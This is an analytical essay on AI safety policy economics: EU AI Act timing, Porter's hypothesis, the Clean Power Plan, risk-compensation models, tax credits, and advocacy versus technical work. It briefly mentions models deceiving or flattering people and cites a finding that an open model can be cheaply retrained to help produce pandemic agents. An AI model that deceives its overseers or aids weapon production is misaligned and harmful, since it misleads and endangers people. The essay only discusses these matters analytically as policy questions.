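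| High-risk AI | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses | August 2, 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's confirmation, and no later than December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after the confirmation, and no later than August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2028 |

The EU proposed that its rules take effect once guidance was available, rather than once compliance fell to a certain price. The proposal also set the latest dates by which the rules would take effect, and it came three months before Frazier suggested a similar deadline on the podcast.

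Governments and members of the European Parliament dropped the link because it made the starting date uncertain. By February 2026 a draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, already had fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the governments' reactions. Germany thought the Commission's idea went in the right direction but risked "prolonging uncertainty." It also complained that nobody had explained how the Commission would judge whether the guidance was adequate, and it wanted member states to have more say in that judgment if the link was kept. Denmark, Estonia, Ireland and Sweden also favored fixed dates.

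In March, Parliament committees voted 101 to 9 for a joint report that rejected the link as too uncertain, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. When Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May, a Parliament spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service that they hoped fixed dates would improve clarity and predictability, according to its article *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

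Legislators therefore accepted the argument for waiting, but they did not tie the start of the duties to the Commission's confirmation that guidance was ready. They fixed the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, which gave companies certainty and the full delay. The public lost the chance of earlier protection, because the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months sooner if the Commission had confirmed on December 1, 2026 that the guidance was ready.

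The sample clause would avoid some of these difficulties. It sets numerical criteria, which Germany found missing from the Commission's plan. A company can also buy a $10,000 test at short notice, whereas the high-risk duties require new systems for managing risk, data and records. Uncertainty about the starting date would therefore do less harm under a law that requires a single test than under a broad law like the AI Act. But fixed dates can be unreliable too, since the EU postponed the August 2026 date only about five weeks beforehand.

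Austria proposed instead to start the duties on time and delay only the penalties. Regulators could have given guidance and asked for corrections until the penalties began. A pathogen law could similarly ban the export of any model that its developer already knows to be dangerous as soon as the law takes effect, but wait until the cheap tool is available before fining developers who failed to test.

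## Whether methods that pay for themselves still need a law

The fall in cost that ends a company's opposition to a safety law may also make the law unnecessary. This challenges Premise 6, that a law still adds something once safety methods are cheap. A company has a reason to adopt a method that raises its profit even without a law, and it still has a reason to resist a law requiring a method that lowers its profit.

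This dilemma depends on two assumptions that aren't very realistic: that companies know which methods pay for themselves, and that a company adopts a method either completely or not at all.

### Porter and his critics

Economists have debated a similar question since the 1990s. Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, and Claas van der Linde claimed that strict environmental rules push companies to invent better technology, and that the savings offset the cost of complying. This implies that companies overlook profitable changes until a rule makes them look. For example, a factory that has to cut its waste might discover that it was throwing away chemicals it could sell.

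Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such offsets are special cases. In standard economic theory, a profit-maximizing company has already made every change that saves it money, so a new rule can only add to its costs. Their data also went against Porter. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion, under 2 percent of that spending.

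The $102 billion doesn't include the benefits of cleaner air and water, so the rules may well have been worth their cost to the public. A few methods may also have recovered everything companies spent on them, even though the average was low. But if AI safety rules resemble pollution rules, companies probably won't be glad of them afterward.

### An emission goal reached without its rule

The Clean Power Plan looked expensive but turned out to be largely redundant. The EPA finalized it in August 2015 to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, and projected that emissions would fall to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Using its own modeling, the agency also predicted billions of dollars in compliance costs. Twenty-seven states joined the lawsuits against the plan, according to NAAG, an association of state attorneys general. The plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended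 it in February 2016 and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019.

Power companies reached the goal anyway, 11 years early. Their 2019 emissions were 33 percent below the 2005 level, according to the environmental group NRDC (2020). By 2020 they were down 38 percent, although the pandemic contributed to that year's drop.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tracking Power Sector Changes in the Years Since the Clean Power Plan* identifies cheap natural gas as the main reason for the cut, and also credits cheaper renewable energy and environmental policies. The Carbon Tax Center's *The Good News Trump Couldn't Kill* (2020) instead attributes 62 percent of the cut to clean electricity, in which it includes energy savings, and 38 percent to gas replacing coal. In either account, much of the change saved power companies money.

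Opposition to the plan continued even as its goal became easier to reach. Of the 22 states still opposing it, 19 moved significantly from coal to gas or renewables between 2015 and 2019, according to the State Impact Center's *Like It or Not, the Power Sector is Decarbonizing*. Many of these states probably objected more to federal control than to the change in fuel. In 2022, the Supreme Court agreed, 6 to 3, that Congress had not authorized the EPA to set emission caps in this way.

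The rule that replaced the plan was much lighter. The EPA predicted in 2019 that emissions would fall 35 percent by 2030 under the new rule. Storrow (2019), in *EPA sees falling emissions, but not from its climate plan*, found that almost none of that cut would come from the rule. An industry can easily accept a rule that changes so little.

These events don't show that regulation as a whole was unnecessary. The Environmental Integrity Project lists rules that forced coal plants to pay for more pollution controls among the causes of the decline, and government support had helped make wind and solar cheap. The EPA's goal was also modest, and a stricter one would have been harder to reach without a law. According to EPA (2017), emissions from the plants covered by the rule were already 19 percent below their 2005 level by 2012, which was more than half of the projected cut, three years before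 the agency finished the rule.

Utilities that switched to cheap gas to save money cut their emissions without trying to. AI companies may have no equivalent, because making a model more useful to customers does not by itself keep other people from misusing it.

### Methods that pay up to a point

A company may not know that a safety method would pay for itself. Young companies tend to look for gains they can make within months, and a developer that discovers a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret. Other companies know about a method but don't care, perhaps because their executives think the danger is imaginary. A law could change what all these companies do at very little cost to them. But for companies that don't know about a method, publishing it might work just as well, since RLHF (training on human preferences) spread without a law.

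A more important reason for a law is that a method can pay for itself as a whole even when its last and most protective part does not. Developers can often choose how strong to make a safeguard. For instance, they can set a classifier to catch more attacks if they accept more false alarms. Suppose a company can improve a safeguard in four steps that cost $10 million each.

| Step | Gain to the company, $ millions | Gain to everyone else, $ millions |
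|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 40 |
| Second | 12 | 40 |
| Third | 4 | 30 |
| Fourth | 1 | 20 |
| All four | 47 | 130 |

The four steps together cost the company $40 million and bring it $47 million, so the safeguard pays for itself, with a $7 million profit. But the company would make $22 million by stopping after the second step, so without a law it will stop there. A law requiring all four steps would reduce its profit by $15 million and bring everyone else another $50 million in benefits.

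Suppose researchers cut the cost of each step to $5 million. The company still stops after two, because the third step brings it only $4 million. The law would now cost the company $5 million instead of $15 million and would add the same protection as before. Research has made the law easier to pass without making it redundant. If the cost of each step fell to $3 million, the company would take the third step voluntarily, and the law would add only the fourth.

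The dilemma is therefore much weaker for a method that a company can adopt to varying degrees, and strongest for one that it must adopt completely or not at all, such as a single software fix.

Nobody has measured how far a profitable level of AI safety falls short of what the public needs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests how large the gap could be under pessimistic assumptions. In its model, an AI company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator can move computing power from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. This lowers a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. The starting figures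 are assumptions, so the results do not measure how dangerous AI is.

Gan also points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and that useful safety work can advance both. If a law required companies to use a fixed share of their computing power for safety, a company could meet much of the requirement with research that improves its product and that it would have done anyway.

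### Promises and proof

A company that adopts a safeguard voluntarily can drop it when the cost rises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026 removed it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

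Exempting close races from the pledge to pause is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the exemption removed the pledge when it mattered most. Cheaper safety methods could make a pause less likely to be necessary, but they can do little to reduce the ground a company loses by pausing while its competitors continue.

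SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, did not prevent the change, because it lets developers weaken their frameworks if they do so openly. A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would have addressed Anthropic's worry about American competitors, but not about Chinese ones. Anthropic has still shown restraint without the pledge, such as by holding back Claude Mythos Preview, but it now decides case by case, which leaves outsiders with fewer commitments to hold it to.

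A law can also help careful companies prove that they are careful. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell. Similarly, a developer that tests its model thoroughly may gain little if its competitors can make the same claims without the tests. If a law requires independent audits, customers can see which developers are careful, and those developers can charge for the extra testing, which makes some safety work profitable.

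Voluntary audits could do part of this, and a company that refused one might arouse suspicion. But a developer with something to hide could choose a lenient auditor, and nobody can enforce the audits in the White House accord.

### When safety gains go into performance

A cheaper safety method may not make AI safer, contrary to the assumption so far, because companies that adopt it might use the improvement to take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster in a car with better brakes.

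*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a related problem in which several developers compete for a single prize. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Higher performance makes a developer more likely to win, but a disaster cancels the prize and harms everyone.

In the model, a developer who uses Y units of computing power for performance and X for safety gets performance p = BYᵝ and safety s = AXᵅ/pᶿ. Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a nine in ten chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the computing power is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve as more of it is used. The most important term is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a large safety tax, and a negative θ means that better systems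 are easier to make safe.

When computing power gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both purposes. If they double X and Y, safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so it improves only if α is greater than θβ. Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, cheaper computing power lowers the risk of disaster under this same condition and otherwise raises it.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If θ is 0.5, doubling spending on both safety and performance lowers that chance to about 8.5 percent. If θ is 1.5, the same doubling raises it to about 11.7 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes. In a real competition, developers might change how they divide their spending, so Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer. They tested their claims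 on many sets of values but did not prove them mathematically.

In the model, a very large subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can raise the risk by pushing competitors to take fewer precautions, even if the recipient is somewhat more careful than the other developers.

The model is about the price of computing power, which developers use for both safety and performance. A cheaper safety method lowers only the cost of safety, so it should help more than cheaper computing power. But a companion model by Trager and others suggests that competition can still erase the gain. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a safety breakthrough lets a company keep the same performance with less risk, or take the same risk with more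 performance. Companies in a close race may choose performance. A small breakthrough can then leave total risk unchanged, while a large one lowers it once companies reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed. Total risk can rise in some versions of the model, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

Competition isn't necessary for this effect. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single AI company that weighs a more capable system against the chance of a catastrophe. In one simple case, when safety research doubles, the company builds a system twice as capable, and the chance of catastrophe stays the same. Early aircraft are a real example. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements made each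 flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. AI companies may still have a lot to gain from more capability, so they are probably more like the early aircraft makers.

Risk compensation is a strong reason to have a law even when safety methods are cheap. If developers must keep risk below a fixed level, they can't use every improvement in safety to justify a more dangerous model. The law would have to set a standard for the whole system, though, because a developer required only to install a particular classifier could still release a more dangerous model behind it. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, reaches a similar conclusion about subsidies, favoring discounts for developers that pass a safety audit over lower prices for everyone.

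### Faster deployment and uneven adoption

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks commercially useful safety work may increase the danger. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the example of RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race to build far more capable systems. Nielsen calls alignment research "market-supplied safety" and argues that it leaves other kinds of safety badly undersupplied, such as preventing the spread of easy ways to make dangerous technologies.

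Nielsen also doubts that alignment will hold once models spread. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars someone could retrain an open model to be much more helpful in producing pandemic agents. Nielsen complains that people confuse control over AI with safety from it. He doesn't think developers should stop aligning their models, but he would rather see more work on institutions and defenses outside the AI companies.

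Nobody knows how much RLHF sped up the AI race. Companies had a strong commercial reason to make chatbots useful and would probably have found another way, perhaps somewhat later. The acceleration also matters less if the main danger is losing control of AI, which alignment research might reduce, than if it is what people will do with AI.

In Nielsen's view, the methods with the lowest alignment tax are the most worrying because they make AI most attractive to buyers. Safeguards that customers dislike can also speed up deployment if the company would otherwise have held the model back. But his argument supports regulation more strongly than it supports avoiding cheap safety methods. If the market already pays for the kinds of safety customers want, governments should concentrate on the kinds it doesn't pay for.

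Some advocates of regulation object that, without rules, new safety methods will hurt the companies that use them. In their view, careful companies will adopt the methods and slow down, while reckless ones skip them, attract more investment and use their better models to build the next generation. Suppose two companies start with equal capability, and the reckless one doubles its capability every year while the careful one improves by 90 percent a year because of its safety work. After five years, the reckless company is 29 percent ahead.

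The risk of falling behind a reckless competitor is a serious objection to safety methods that slow a company a lot, but a much weaker one to methods that slow it only slightly. If a reckless company doubled its capability every year and safety work held a careful company to 99 percent of that yearly improvement, the reckless company would lead by about 2.5 percent after five years. A single research breakthrough could reverse that lead. A method that improved the product would put the careful company ahead. So far, the leading companies have stayed fairly close in capability despite their different safety policies, though this could change if AI starts to do most of the research.

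A researcher can also reply that companies will use profitable safety methods whether or not a law requires them. AE Studio makes this case when it presents alignment as a competitive advantage, and the spread of RLHF supports it. Someone who doubts that strict rules will pass therefore has a good reason to work on such methods.

Lower costs are a poor reason to expect the market to provide the safety steps that don't pay for themselves. In the four-step example, cutting the cost of the fourth step from $10 million to $5 million would not change what an unregulated company does, because the step is worth only $1 million to it. The saving would matter only if a law required the step, or if researchers could cut the cost below $1 million.

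## Choosing which safety costs to reduce

An engineer who wants to make safety laws easier to pass or enforce has to decide which safety costs to reduce. Reducing many of them would have little political effect, because companies never objected to them or would have reduced them without the engineer's help.

### Technology to drive governance

In early 2026 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that engineers who care about AI governance should build technology that makes developers' conduct easier to measure and good conduct cheaper, rather than do pure alignment research or move into politics. He considers this the most useful work that people with strong technical skills can do now. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, the lab that built Docent, so his organization would benefit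 if funders agreed with him.

Steinhardt thinks safety work inside AI companies does little to change the incentives those companies face. Company leaders still decide whether to use a new safeguard, and they are under commercial pressure. Politics already has many experienced operators, and an engineer who joins them stops using technical skills that few other people have.

His examples come mostly from climate policy and food safety. Oil and gas sites leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. By his account, operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the EU has since required imported fossil fuels to meet satellite-verified standards. He proposes several technologies that might do something similar for AI.

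| Technology | Intended effect | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks for deception, flattery and similar behavior | Developers compete for good scores | Satellite images of methane leaks |
| Standard evaluations, and methods for counting training computation | Regulators can compare developers and enforce thresholds | Rollers that simulate a road, used to test fuel economy |
| Cheap evaluation of agents | Thorough checks become normal practice | Solar power, pasteurized milk |
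| Audit tools that protect trade secrets | Outsiders can examine a model without copying it | Electric cars, which reduced the conflict between convenience and clean air |

A similar earlier essay, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, adds hardware that would make limits on computation enforceable, and better security for model weights.

The historical examples support the argument about measurement better than the one about cost. Regulators could not have set fuel economy standards without a repeatable test. But subsidies and mandates for solar power came before it was cheap, and most American laws on pasteurization came decades after the process was cheap. In Steinhardt's account of solar power, the market took over once the price fell. That is a good result, but the low price replaced political pressure instead of helping a law pass.

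He also gives no estimate of how much good each kind of work does, so his ranking of the three careers rests on his judgment. His preferred work sometimes depends on alignment research. For example, building a benchmark for deception requires being able to tell when a model is deceiving people, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### Four questions about a project

Steinhardt's proposal still leaves an engineer with a long list of possible projects. Four questions can help compare their likely political effects:

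1. Is this cost a stated or likely reason for opposing a rule?
2. How far can research lower it?
3. Would the reduction come before the relevant vote?
4. Would companies have paid for the work anyway?

A project with a bad answer to any one of these will probably have little political effect, however good the other answers are.

The relevant vote is easiest to identify in California, where legislators could take up mandatory independent testing in their 2027 session. In Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats take over the House that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), compulsory rules on frontier models have support in both parties, but the timing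 is uncertain because the parties will divide control of Congress and the White House. Other states may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Later votes matter too, since legislatures often return to a law to tighten or weaken it.

### Three candidates

**Cheaper agent evaluation.** In 2024 companies complained more about the lack of agreed tests than about the price of testing. Cheaper tools could help indirectly, because outsiders are more likely to trust a test that many of them can afford to repeat, but this is a guess. Research can probably cut the cost of reading agents' records by a lot and the cost of trials with human volunteers by much less. The timing is favorable, since tools such as Docent already exist and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. Companies would pay for some of the work. Steinhardt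 reports that most demand is for checks on toxic output, invented facts and compliance, while demand for tests of deception or of long, complex tasks is only starting.

A safeguard for open-weight models that kept working after users modified them would answer a legitimate complaint about SB 1047. Researchers have tested one candidate, filtering the training data, only on small models. Someone would still have to train a large filtered model and let outsiders attack it for months, which probably won't happen before a vote in 2027. Open-weight developers have some reason to pay for this research because they want to avoid a ban, but closed developers have almost none.

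**Lower overhead from safety classifiers.** The running cost of classifiers was not among the main objections to SB 1047, and Anthropic has since cut the extra computation to about 1 percent for one of its models. Anthropic and Google paid for the research themselves, and companies also have a commercial reason to reduce wrongful refusals. A public funder would do better to fund a ready-made biology classifier for startups, though a company might do part of that work, as Meta did when it released a free general-purpose classifier, Llama Guard, in 2023.

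The next table gives numbers for these answers. Every figure is a guess that assumes favorable answers in the rows above it.

| Chance that... | Agent evaluation | Open-weight safeguards | Classifier overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost is a real reason for opposition | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Research can lower it substantially | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| The reduction comes before the vote | 60% | 30% | 90% |
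| Companies would not have paid for it | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| All four are true | 6.3% | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The order of the top two depends on the guesses. If open-weight research has a 40 percent chance of success instead of 20, its total rises to 6.7 percent and it moves into first place. Classifier overhead is much more clearly last, since doubling all four of its figures, capped at 100 percent, would raise its total to only 2.4 percent.

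Even 6 percent may overstate the political effect, because a bill can still fail after its sponsors have answered one objection. The table also leaves out what each project costs and how much safer it would make AI if no law passed. Someone who expects legislators to do nothing might reasonably reverse the order and work on classifiers, which companies will use even without a law.

### Who would pay

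Outside money matters most for projects that companies won't fund. One proposal would use tax credits to change what companies fund. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) suggests a 25 percent credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years.

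The proposal doesn't specify whether the credit applies to all qualifying spending or only to the increase. If a company raises its spending from $100 million to $140 million, it would receive $35 million under the broad reading and $10 million under the narrow one. Under either reading, it would receive nothing the next year if it kept spending at $140 million. A company could therefore receive more credit by raising its budget a little every year than by making a large increase at once, even if the danger required quick work.

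Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package. No such credit seems to have become law.

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader use of the tax code. They say AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Their plan combines a research credit, an incentive for customers who buy secure products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. They model the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidized drugs for rare diseases. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit worked by changing where they spent additional money. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the following decades.

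Tax officials would struggle to tell safety research from research that improves the product, whereas a regulator can check whether a drug treats a disease. Arbel acknowledges this, and notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable. He argues that a company would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy to capability work, because it already has enough incentive to do that work.

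But even without a scheme, a company could claim the credit for work it had planned to do anyway, such as training a model to follow instructions. If half of the research claimed under a 25 percent credit would have happened without it, taxpayers pay 50 cents for each additional dollar of research. That could still be a good price if the additional research is on something like open-weight safeguards, so the credit would work better if it covered a short list of neglected projects.

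The customer incentive would also reach foreign developers who sell in the United States. Arbel's example is a 10 percent credit for using certified models. Suppose a certified model costs $105 to use and an ordinary one costs $100. The credit lowers the certified model's cost to $94.50, which gives the customer a reason to choose it. But the government pays $10.50 to offset a $5 difference, and it also needs a certification test that developers can't easily game.

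An earlier draft of the tax plan included penalties. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it, describes surcharges for preventable safety risks and repayment of past credits after a serious failure, with the money going to independent safety research. The difficulties he lists include lobbying, the lack of accepted measures and the risk that companies will move abroad. Penalties would also give companies a reason to oppose the plan, and the threat of repaying several years of credits might tempt a company to hide an accident.

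Companies could instead pay into a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the assessors. A company that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026. A fund that buys many assessments would also have a reason to finance cheaper methods. But the contributions would be voluntary, so a company unhappy with its assessments could stop paying.

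Under an advance market commitment, which O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest, the buyer pays only if someone delivers the product. In 2007 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. They paid manufacturers extra for early doses in return for a low price later.

A similar commitment could fix the weak incentive to build the $10,000 evaluation tool that O'Keefe and Frazier imagine. If a government added $50,000 for each of the first 400 evaluations, the builder could earn an extra $20 million. The method suits evaluation tools and perhaps open-weight safeguards, because the buyer can specify in advance what the product has to do. No one can yet write that specification for detecting hidden deception, so the method doesn't suit it. A commenter on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentioned in 2024 that a group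 was considering such a commitment for AI safety, but no detailed proposal seems to have followed.

### Whether the money should go to advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the lobbying group Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that political effort is scarcer than knowledge. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. In his view, people already understand why developers take too many risks, and several sensible remedies, including outside audits and whistleblower protection, are available but lack enough support to pass.

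He estimated that his group's strict model bill would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue. If that is right, compliance was already cheap and companies resisted anyway, which directly challenges the case for cheaper methods. The figure comes from the bill's own supporters, but it is consistent with the other evidence that cost was a minor reason for opposition.

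Green-Lowe also thought that waiting would not reduce the opposition. He counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and said at least some of them would notice any serious bill whenever it appeared. He warned that even a bill introduced in May 2025 with overwhelming support might not produce working rules until October 2027, and that a movement built from nothing might need until 2030.

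He mainly objected to policy research, such as white papers and academic articles. In a reply to a reader, he said he had no complaints about technical research and expected companies to adopt most good safety ideas soon after someone invented them. He and Steinhardt therefore disagree less than they seem to about what engineers should do. Their larger disagreements are over what legislators are missing and where donors should give additional money.

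Steinhardt argues that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI, but that regulators can't require what they can't measure. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, also worries that current evaluations aren't mature enough for the ways governments expect to use them. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in AI governance, describes a gap between the technology that regulation assumes and the technology that exists. Koonin considers verification one of the basic obstacles to enforcing rules on frontier development.

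The claim about measurement is too strong if taken literally. A legislature can require companies to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers or pay for the harm they cause without any test of how dangerous a model is. California passed SB 53 while the science of evaluation was still immature. Utah's bill would have required similar disclosures, and better tests would not have overcome the White House's opposition to it. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast, though there is no evidence that voters chose him because of AI.

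When a law demands a result, such as a model that can't help a novice make a virus, measurement becomes the scarcer resource. Without a credible test, a regulator with the power to block releases will either block them arbitrarily or not block them at all. California's panel has recommended mandatory testing, and AI weighed heavily in the 2026 elections, so the need for good tests is more urgent now than when Green-Lowe wrote. Advocates are still needed to get such a law passed.

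The amounts already being spent also matter to a donor. Many advocates of regulation would have to oppose Leading the Future, which has $100 million behind it. An extra $5 million would equal 5 percent of that sum, but half of CAISI's maximum budget for 2026. A few million dollars would therefore probably change the supply of good tests far more than the balance of political spending. The money might still do more good in politics, since a small campaign can sometimes decide a close vote.
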